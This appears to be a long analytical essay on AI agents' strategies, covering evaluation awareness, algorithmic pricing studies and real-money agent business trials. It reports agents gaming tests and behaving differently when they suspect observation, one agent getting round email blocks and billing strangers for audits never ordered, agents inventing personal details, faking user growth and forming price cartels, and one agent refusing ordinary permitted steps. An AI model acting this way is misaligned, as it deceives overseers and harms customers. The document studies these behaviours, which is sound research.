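Some of Fable 5.2's suspicions were correct. Andon Labs says in its public description that suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt and that customers may demand refunds at any time. But a real shopkeeper faces these problems too and still has to buy stock. Awareness of the test seems to have made the model trade worse, so its ranking may understate what it could do in a business it believed was real.

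Its memory of the paper shows that the test is now in at least one model's training data, which also makes it harder to judge whether any strategy is new. Press articles about Opus 4.6's cartel and its invented quotes have been on the web since February 2026, so a later model that does the same may be copying Opus 4.6. Fish and colleagues raised this worry about research on algorithmic collusion in general. An agent could also learn from such reports which behaviour the testers look for.

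Models have recognised other benchmarks and used that knowledge. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, recognised the questions as a known test and decrypted the answers. This awareness raised its score in a way the designers had not intended, whereas Fable 5.2 gained nothing from such awareness.

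### Measuring the effect of awareness

A model's suspicions appear in its transcript only if it writes them down. Testing whether they change its behaviour requires varying the belief while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* with a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. One condition used the normal prompt, and the other added a sentence at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

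| Model | Took the shortcut, normal prompt | Took the shortcut, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. This directly demonstrates that Fable 5.2's conduct can depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. The result comes from a single environment, which peralice chose because the earlier models had cheated on it and the change of wording seemed the most telling. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

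The sentence, though, indicates both that the model is in a test and that the test is about behaviour. An agent that thought its task was to get a high score could reasonably conclude that honesty was part of the score. A second control, with a line about a benchmark that measures speed, would separate the effect of suspecting observation from the effect of understanding the goal better.

A further result supports the first reading. On a larger collection of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had unintended, exploitable flaws. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 overall. The newer model improved mainly on tests that it could tell apart from real work.

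To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator review each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such scores in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

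cheema's complaint is that these percentages leave out what readers most need to know. Awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, but it could have made the model more honest or less so, by a little or a lot. Anthropic gives almost no estimate of either. The differences between models are also too small to explain their conduct in the Arena. Opus 5, the keenest cartel member, had the lowest score of the four, and Opus 5.5 was only four points higher.

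Internal readings are necessary because a model's written reasoning may omit its suspicions. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace of this in its reasoning. A vending-machine transcript that doesn't mention a simulation is therefore not evidence that the model believed its customers were real.

Other researchers change the internal states directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method that finds the patterns of activity associated with test awareness in openly available models, then strengthens or weakens them while the model works. The prompt stays the same, which avoids the ambiguity of adding a sentence to it. Applied to a vending-machine agent, the method could show whether the agent would still invent quotes when its test awareness was reduced. It requires access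 to the network itself, which outsiders do not have for Claude or GPT models.

Developers may also find it hard to train away evaluation awareness. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which the awareness increased even though the researchers had removed every example that showed it. The speaker expects the same for anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning.

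### Which way the error runs

Suppose a model cheats on 34% of tasks when it suspects nothing and on 7% when it believes it is being tested, and it suspects a test 43% of the time. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 22%, while customers would see 34%. If the model instead treats a simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt, and so cheats more in tests than in real use, testers would overstate the danger. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 give reasons to expect both effects, even within one family of models.

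A model might therefore form more or fewer cartels in a real market than it does in the Arena. The tests show that a model can organise a cartel by email if it has done so, but they are much weaker evidence of how inclined it is to do so elsewhere. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals could reflect a lasting objection to price fixing or a correct guess about what Andon Labs was looking for, and its transcripts would read much the same either way. Andon Labs also lets models run businesses with real money, where a model can no longer justify its conduct by saying that its customers do not exist.

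## Pricing algorithms at petrol stations and online shops

Researchers studying a real market usually see only prices, whereas in the experiments so far they could read an agent's table, code or written plans. Firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use or when they adopted it, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. Researchers also cannot normally force a shop to cut its price and watch how its rivals respond, as they can in the laboratory. They have to infer from prices that a firm uses pricing software, and then work out whether the software learned anything.

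### Finding the software in the price record

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers had a detailed price history for the whole country, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

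Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain how they drew one up. They tracked four features of each station's pricing:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change
- how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each of the four features, the researchers tested every week as a possible date for a lasting change in a station's behaviour and kept the week with the strongest evidence. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four dates fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

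That share is weak evidence by itself, because about 24% of stations would qualify by chance if the four weeks were scattered at random over three years and the researchers discarded no weak changes. The timing is much better evidence. Chance would not explain why most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which is when the software seems to have reached the German market, judging by vendors' promotional material.

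Which stations count as adopters also depends on the features used to classify them. A January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues used three features, including the average size of price changes, and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. Some labels are therefore probably wrong, but random labelling errors would tend to hide an effect of the software rather than create a false one.

Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, which is a harder problem because a well-managed station might adopt it and raise its margins for unrelated reasons. The researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of whether its headquarters was supporting the software, perhaps with subsidies or training. They estimated the software's effect using only the part of adoption explained by this support, because a decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on one station's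 manager or a new road nearby. The estimate would be wrong if brands made other changes at the same time, such as taking more control over local prices.

### One, two or three stations

A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, after tax. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. The effect depended on who else was in the market:

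| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopted | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopted | Up by almost 40% |

The last figure compares these markets with similar-sized ones where nobody adopted pricing algorithms. The page for a talk Ershov gave after publication, hosted by MSI (2024), gives a somewhat different estimate of the increase, 30%.

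Stations without local rivals serve as a control. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, margins at these stations should have risen too, but they did not. Nor did the average margin rise where one station used the software and its rival still priced by hand, as it should have if the software simply charged more. The increase therefore seems to come from the way the programs interact.

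Pricing programs can interact without punishing each other for price cuts. Clark and Ershov could not observe whether stations in the same market used the same software. If the stations did, their programs might have reached high prices by making matching choices, as Douglas and colleagues' identical bandit algorithms did, or the vendor might have coordinated its customers' prices.

After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Punisher behaves this way in the three-town example, whereas Copier follows its rival in both directions. However, a programmer could produce the same prices with a one-line rule to match every cut at once, so this pattern does not show that the algorithms learned the strategy themselves.

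### The year before margins rose

The best evidence that the software learned is the delay before margins began to rise. In the 2021 draft, which examined markets with two stations, the delay lasted about a year after both had adopted the software. The stations began responding more strongly to price cuts at around the same time. A fixed rule for matching cuts should have taken effect within days. Assad and colleagues compare the delay to the slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

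The simulated sellers are only loosely comparable to petrol stations. The fastest of them needed about 400,000 rounds, which would take a station more than a century at ten price changes a day. If the German software learned to keep prices high, it must have used a much faster method or been trained extensively before stations began using it. Clark and Ershov say that such programs first train on historical data.

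Nobody outside the industry knows which method the stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there. A published description of a2i's algorithm, summarised in the 2021 draft, does not mention experimenting with prices. The algorithm seems closer to passive learning, in which a program adapts to rivals' past behaviour. A passive learner that always picks the best price for the moment cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, because it never gives up current profit for later profit. It is unclear from the description whether a2i's program plans further ahead.

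Several other things could produce a year's delay:

- *People learned.* Station owners may have gradually raised the minimum prices that they allow the software to set. One vendor's estimate that 80–90% of owners leave the default settings alone counts against this.
- *The vendor changed the program.* An update that added a price-matching rule in 2018 would raise margins about a year after most stations had adopted.
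- *Something else happened in 2018.* Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the draft's data end in December 2018, so the period of higher margins is short. An unrelated event that affected these markets more than others would look the same.

Margins can change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. A joint study by DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, and ZEW Mannheim found that German petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre after new fuel-price rules took effect in April 2026 (DICE, 2026). The 2021 draft attributes an increase of 3.2 cents to the software.

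Comparing stations that adopted at different times could help separate these explanations. If each pair of programs learned from its own market, margins should rise about a year after adoption in every market, whatever the calendar date. If margins rose everywhere in the same month, an update or an outside event would be a more likely cause. A vendor's release notes would also help.

### Rules that coax rivals back up

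Prices at online shops can fall and later rise even when the pricing software does not learn. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) studied sellers that use repricing tools, which react automatically to rivals' prices. Sellers that started using such a tool cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by about 10%. Many of the tools' rules undercut the cheapest competitor, so two sellers that both use such a rule soon drive the price down to their minimum.

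Repricing companies responded by writing "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the cheaper one makes all the sales, selling 20 − p units at a price of p. The first seller always undercuts the second by 1. The second does the same until its price would fall to 4, and then jumps to 16. The first immediately raises its price to 15, which is now enough to undercut the second. Prices then fall gradually to 5 before the next jump.

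Over the whole cycle, the two sellers together earn an average of about 89 a round. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100, while two sellers that kept undercutting each other would end up earning nothing. The resetting rule involves no threat of retaliation. It works because the rival's rule is to stay just below the lowest price, and it fails against a rival that stays at 4.

Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a resetting rule. The data also allow something close to a deviation test. The repricing company's system sometimes became overloaded and skipped a scheduled reset, so whether a seller raised its price depended on chance. Rivals charged more on days when the reset went through.

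A 9.67% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would take a price index from 100 to about 100.6. The two figures come from different sets of markets, but they suggest that resetting may so far have done little more than reverse the earlier fall. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycling, which was still fairly rare in the data, could become much more common.

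People invented the resetting strategy, although it was new to these markets and responds to what rivals do. Its history shows that prices can rise long after sellers adopt pricing software because people take time to learn how to use it. The German price data alone cannot rule out that the same thing happened in Germany.

Two written pricing rules can also interact to produce a result that nobody planned. Brown and MacKay describe an Amazon seller that priced a book at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of price changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book reaches $24 million after 52 rounds, which is roughly the price this book reached. The unplanned result was not a strategy, since nobody was going to buy the book at that price.

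### Fast sellers and slow sellers

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise merely because some firms reprice more often than others. They collected hourly prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays. The first two reacted quickly to price changes by the slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

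To see why speed matters, suppose two shops have no costs. Each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If they choose prices at the same time, the competitive price is $6 and each earns $72. Now suppose one shop reprices every hour and the other only on Sundays.

| Slow shop's price | Fast shop's best reply | Slow shop earns | Fast shop earns |
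|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $72.00 | $72.00 |
| $6.75 | $6.38 | $75.94 | $81.28 |
| $9.00 | $7.50 | $81.00 | $112.50 |

The slow shop does best at $9, because it knows that if it cuts its price, the fast shop will cut its own by half as much within the hour. The fast shop then charges $7.50, its most profitable reply. Both shops charge more than $6, although neither punishes the other or learns anything.

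Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to their data and estimated that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. These estimates depend on the model, since the slower retailers may also have more loyal customers. But slower retailers did charge higher prices, as the theory predicts.

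Differences in speed do not explain the German results as well, because margins there rose only when every station had adopted a pricing algorithm. Brown and MacKay suggest that the cause may be either collusion or what they call symmetric commitment, in which all the firms use fast rules that depend on one another's prices. They prove that simple rules of this kind can support prices as high as a cartel's, even without a scheme to punish firms that stop cooperating.

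### Auditing a seller for regret

Because many explanations can fit the same prices, the computer scientist Jason Hartline and co-authors propose that regulators audit the data a seller's algorithm collects, without inspecting its code. The audit measures regret, which is the profit the seller lost by not following the best alternative rule. The alternatives are simple substitutions, such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $9 instead".

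Suppose a shop charged $10 on 50 days and $8 on another 50. An auditor estimates its average daily profit at each price:

| | At $8 | At $9 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days when it charged $10 | $95 | $115 | $100 |
| Days when it charged $8 | $60 | $40 | $20 |

The shop earned $80 a day on average. No single price would have done better over the whole period, since $8 or $9 would have earned $77.50 a day and $10 only $60. But charging $9 on the days it charged $10, and keeping its other prices the same, would have earned $87.50. The shop's regret is the difference, $7.50 a day. A shop passes if its regret shrinks towards zero as its data accumulate.

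The estimates depend on the shop's own experiments with other prices, so an algorithm that never varies its price produces little data to audit. In a later version of the proposal, the auditor fills such gaps by assuming the highest regret that the available data allow.

Failing the audit proves that the seller kept charging a price when another would have earned more immediately, but not that it was threatening to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which do respond to price cuts, would fail because they lose about 0.03 a round by staying at 1.78. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners cannot punish anyone, but they would also fail because they lose $0.20 a round by cooperating.

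The slow shop in the example above earns more at $9 than it would at $6.75, because the fast shop would respond to the lower price. An auditor who assumed the fast shop would stay at $7.50 would calculate that the slow shop loses about $10 by charging $9, and would mistake a sensible price for evidence of collusion.

A pass means that the seller's prices were close to the best available, given what its rivals charged. If every seller in a market like Nisan and Zerah's passed, prices would be near the competitive level. A pass by one seller is much weaker evidence of competitive pricing, because a rival may be keeping prices high. The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternatives the seller's prices are compared with. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level when one seller does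 as well as the best single price and the other optimises against it, even though neither makes threats. The substitution rules in Hartline's audit are meant to catch sellers that a rival could manipulate in this way.

Sellers could also cheat by overstating their costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where each unit costs 1, a seller that claimed a cost of about 1.35 could make 1.78 look like its most profitable price when its rival also charges 1.78. A regulator would need independent evidence of what the goods cost.

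Even an accurate audit may not reveal what an algorithm has learned. Fixed and Punisher from the three-town example have identical records until a rival cuts its price, so an audit of those records would find the same regret in both. A regulator can use an audit to identify a price that needs explaining, without access to the code, but needs to experiment on the algorithm itself to distinguish a learned strategy from a learning error.

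### The regulator's view in 2026

In March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, described four routes to coordinated prices in *AI and collusion* (2026). Firms may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. They may share information through a common supplier. They may each use software that reacts predictably to the others. Finally, advanced AI systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

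The online retailers studied by Musolff and by Brown and MacKay fit the third route. The German stations could fit the second, third or fourth, depending on how their software works, which nobody has examined. The only real-world studies the CMA cites are those by Assad and colleagues and by Musolff, and it says the field has reached no overall consensus. Its evidence about language models that set prices comes from simulations, including those by Fish and colleagues. The CMA advises firms that use such models to test how a prompt's wording affects prices and to consider explicitly instructing the models not to collude.

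Newer field data also suggest that learning algorithms do not always raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) relate prices to an index of algorithm use and to how hard it is for consumers to search. The harder it was to search, the lower the prices that accompanied heavy algorithm use. Their explanation is that algorithms can also learn to bid less against one another for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs. But the index measures algorithm use only indirectly, and the pattern does not show whether a program or a person decided to bid less.

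The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit. It is screening markets for signs of algorithmic collusion.

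## Language models that run businesses with real money

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs tested language models by having them run real businesses. The researchers could read every message the agents sent, which nobody outside the industry can do with the software behind German petrol prices, but they could not control the customers or the websites the agents depended on. The agents' instructions were to make money or to grow a business. A behaviour in these trials goes beyond the programming if neither the prompt nor the rules called for it, although the training data may still contain it.

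### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, language models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email.

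The rules barred unsolicited messages. Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours, refunds had to be easy, and the business could not sell anything that a chatbot would provide on request. The agents opened shops with names like Santa Picked Up, Same Day Funeral Programs and Rescheck Desk, and all fifteen lost money.

| | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
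|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses. The business selling funeral programmes brought in the most money, $338, but also made the largest loss, $503, while the business with the smallest loss, $18, sold nothing.

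With so few sales, luck could also have decided the ranking. Randomly reassigning Astra and Fable's ten losses between the two models would produce a gap between their average losses at least as large as the actual one about a quarter of the time. Three more sales at $128 would have moved Neon from last place to second, if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

Sales are a better guide than profit here. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales while spending only about a fifth more than Neon, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. Every sale came through Google's advertising. Faisal reports that 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at Fable's rate imply roughly 650 clicks. At the 4% rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales worth $1,640, still slightly less than Fable spent.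 Most of its loss therefore came from how few visitors bought anything. New shops often have this problem, and the agents had only 77 hours to fix it.

### Did Astra decide to do nothing?

According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". If so, Astra found the best plan available in this trial without anyone suggesting it.

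Astra's conduct doesn't fit that description very well. It spent $65 per business on advertising, which an agent that had made this calculation would have saved. It also read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, although an agent that avoids spending still has reason to accept money. Astra refused to agree to websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that allowed none. Excessive caution about rules explains all of this, and it would also keep spending low without any calculation about profit. Andon Labs could check by running Astra again with the terms already accepted and a longer delivery limit. If it then advertised and sold like Fable, its first place was a by-product of how it read the rules.

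The models also handled sign-up forms differently. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, while Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Inventing a date helps an agent get past the form, but it is also the most ordinary way to complete a form that requires an answer. Neon also finished tasks that the other two models passed to a human, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. All three models had the same rules and tools, so the difference more likely comes from the models themselves, though two forms are very little evidence.

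### Invoices that nobody had asked for

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) had fewer restrictions. Seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, a payment account and an email address, and had 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

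Running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, nearly eight times what the agents spent on transactions. Andon Labs did not publish the cost of running the models in its own trial. If it were also $400 per business, it would exceed the losses of fourteen of the fifteen businesses.

The best-known incident involves Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Quinn built a service that checks computer code for faults. It wrote free reports on projects that programmers had published online, and emailed the owners to sell them a fuller audit. When its email provider blocked it, Quinn paid for another and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices for audits they had not ordered and it had not done. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totalled $12,350. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent when people complained about the emails, and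 cancelled every invoice.

According to its written reasoning, Quinn's aim was to use invoices to reach people it could no longer email, since Stripe, the payment company, emails invoices to customers itself. Quinn called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". It considered that people might find an unrequested bill too pushy, but decided that sending one was acceptable because the recipients had already had a free audit. Although this was not Quinn's stated aim, the invoices could have worked like the old fraud of billing people for things they never ordered, which depends on busy recipients paying without checking.

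Confusion is therefore only part of the explanation. Quinn seems to have treated a demand for payment as a form of advertising, but it noticed the problem and found reasons to dismiss it. Its workaround for the email limits looks much more like a strategy. Each time a provider stopped its messages from arriving, Quinn found another way to reach the same people, and nothing in the prompt told it how. An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 did the same when it reached its own email limit, and sent $81 in invoices. Models from two companies found the same workaround, which suggests that it was easy to find, given what both had learned about Stripe in training.

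A model's written reasoning can leave out part of its motive, so Quinn's explanation needs testing. Researchers could rerun Quinn with no limit on email. If it stopped sending the invoices, it had been using them to deliver a sales message. If it still sent them, fraud would be a more plausible explanation.

Bottleneck Labs' headline gives the combined figure, $12,431. One agent accounts for 99% of it, and the seven agents used their tools 27,053 times in all, so the headline, like the striking quotations from Vending-Bench, is a poor guide to typical behaviour. In the same trial, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol sent only 20 sales messages before it tried something else. Bottleneck Labs published the complete records, so readers can at least do their own counts for this trial.

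### Twenty-four hours to grow an app

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an earlier trial by Bottleneck Labs, shows how a short deadline can affect an agent's behaviour. The agent, Saul, took over an iPhone app with 61 users and was prompted to grow the business as much as possible. Login errors stopped Saul from placing advertisements, and bot detectors blocked it from the sites where it tried to post. As the deadline approached, it hired 50 people through a testing service for $99.50 and arranged the campaign so that they had an incentive to pay for the app. Its stated goal was to raise the number of users. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

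Buying users to improve the figures is a familiar trick, and Saul wrote down its purpose, so this is fairly good evidence of a plan. It is weaker evidence of how Saul would run a lasting business, because Saul stopped after 24 hours. In the last 12 of those hours, it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. An owner who expected to be in business next month would have to deal with the lost income and the people annoyed by Saul's emails. The sellers of airline seats in Friedrich and colleagues' market also had little reason for restraint near departure.

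Accidents also affect a short trial more. Saul's computer ran out of memory and froze for three hours, an eighth of the trial, and one of Saul's payment tools was broken from the start. In a longer trial, such accidents would matter less, and researchers could see whether the purchased users and the price cuts depend on the deadline.

### A shop that people kept improving

The longest of these trials is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to generate profits. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

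Claudius lost money through bad decisions rather than any scheme. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to nearly anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. It agreed that a staff discount made little sense when almost all its customers were staff and said it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to please. If that is right, a habit from training led Claudius away from the objective in its prompt, so going against a prompt doesn't show that an agent has developed a strategy.

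Some of Claudius's better ideas came from customers. One employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which started the trade in metal goods. Another suggested taking orders in advance, which Claudius announced as its "Custom Concierge" service. Someone who saw only the announcement might have credited the agent with the idea.

By the time of Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), in December, the shop had expanded to New York and London and had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed a great deal in the meantime:

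- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- They gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, payment links and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost.
- They rewrote its instructions, so that it checked costs and delivery times before quoting a price.
- They added an agent called Clothius to make custom clothing, and a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash to set targets.

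Nobody can say how much each change contributed to the shop's improvement. Anthropic regards the price-checking procedure, which its staff wrote, as one of the most effective. It is less clear that the chief executive, Seymour, helped. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of it. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so better results in a later month could reflect less pressure from customers as well as a better model or inventory system.

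People also stepped in when things went wrong. Claudius and Seymour were ready to fix the price of a large amount of onions in advance until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Claudius also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to take back control. Andon Labs acknowledges in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its shopkeeping agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention from its staff. In one case, a customer asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritise those scores over profit. The shop's results thus depend partly on who intervened and when, and a customer can replace the goal that the designers set.

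### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

The researchers in these trials knew which accounts belonged to agents, but this was uncertain on Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion, declared themselves conscious and published manifestos against humanity. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

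In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) estimated the human share from the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, and one with gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours scores about 1.2. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

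By this measure, 54.8% of the agents showed human influence, 15.3% were autonomous and 29.9% were unclear. These figures cover only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. The other 82% of posters had too few posts to classify, so Li found signs of human influence in about 10% of all posters.

The method can err in both directions. If an agent posts at a random half of its wake-ups, its expected score is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which puts it among the unclear cases even though nobody interfered. Random skipping alone cannot push the long-run score above 1, but a mix of busy and quiet days can, and so can chance when there are only four gaps to measure. Conversely, a person who schedules posts at regular hours can look like an autonomous agent.

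Li's main check uses a shutdown at the end of January, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of posters had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li argues that agents under close human control returned first. But Li also finds an unusually high share of regular posters in the first few days, and attributes it to these agents needing no human to reconnect them. The two explanations contradict each other. The 54.8% is a rough estimate because there are no posts whose authorship is known.

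The evidence about the most famous posts is somewhat stronger. Li traced six themes to their first appearance, and none began with an account that clearly posted regularly. After the restart, anti-human manifestos' share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. The habit of writing about "my human" had another source, Moltbook's own instruction file, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with.

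Even when an agent posts on its own, its owner has partly shaped what it writes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that a Moltbook agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. The same doubt applies to any shop on the open internet said to be run by an agent, because a clever offer may be the agent's idea or an instruction from the owner.

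### Records, repeats and comparisons

A complete log would remove most of this doubt. Bottleneck Labs' software saved screenshots and recorded every message, tool call and piece of written reasoning, so readers can see that Quinn turned to invoices only after two email services had blocked it. With a similar log of what owners typed to their agents, Li would not have had to guess about timing. For Project Vend, the log would need to include each change to the prompt and tools and each intervention by staff, so that researchers could match changes in the shop's results to their causes.

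Logs can't show what would have happened otherwise, and a real business can't be run again under the same conditions. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* mentions a café in Stockholm where Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The GPT model started with the customers and reputation that the café had under Gemini, and ran it at a different time of year, so the two models' results are not comparable. Even in the simulated vending-machine business, where Andon Labs can repeat runs, Claude Opus 5's average balance has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way.

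One compromise is a digital clone, ZenML's term for a simulation that Andon Labs copies from a real business at a particular moment. Researchers could copy Quinn's business as it was just before the second email block and run the simulation 50 times with the block and 50 times without it. But the clone's customers are simulated, so the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

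Running more real businesses at once avoids that problem, but it costs money. If losses varied as widely as they did in December, Andon Labs would need about two dozen businesses per model to reliably detect a gap like the one between Astra and Fable.

Comparison agents would be cheaper. An idle agent would have kept its $1,000, and all fifteen businesses ended with less. A simple program could open a shop with a standard product and spend a fixed sum on advertising. If it sold as much as Fable, Fable's choice of business would have made little difference. Giving a person the same $1,000, tools, rules and 77 hours would show whether anyone could have made a profit.

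## Whether recombining known skills makes a new strategy

Quinn's invoices combined things its model had already learned. Stripe emails invoices to customers, and businesses advertise by email, but nobody had told Quinn to advertise by invoice. On one view, an agent like Quinn only rearranges what it was given, so the strategy came from its programmers or its training data. This is Lovelace's objection, extended to machines that learn. The opposing view is that most human invention is rearrangement too. Gutenberg is credited with inventing his printing press even though it combined movable metal type with a screw press like those winemakers used.

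Both views are partly right, but neither helps decide a particular case. A strategy can consist entirely of known skills without those skills explaining it, just as the alphabet doesn't explain what a contract says. A more useful question is which combinations the agent could already produce before it trained or entered the market.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities that a fixed set of rules allows, as a chess player does when she finds a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden also separates ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history.

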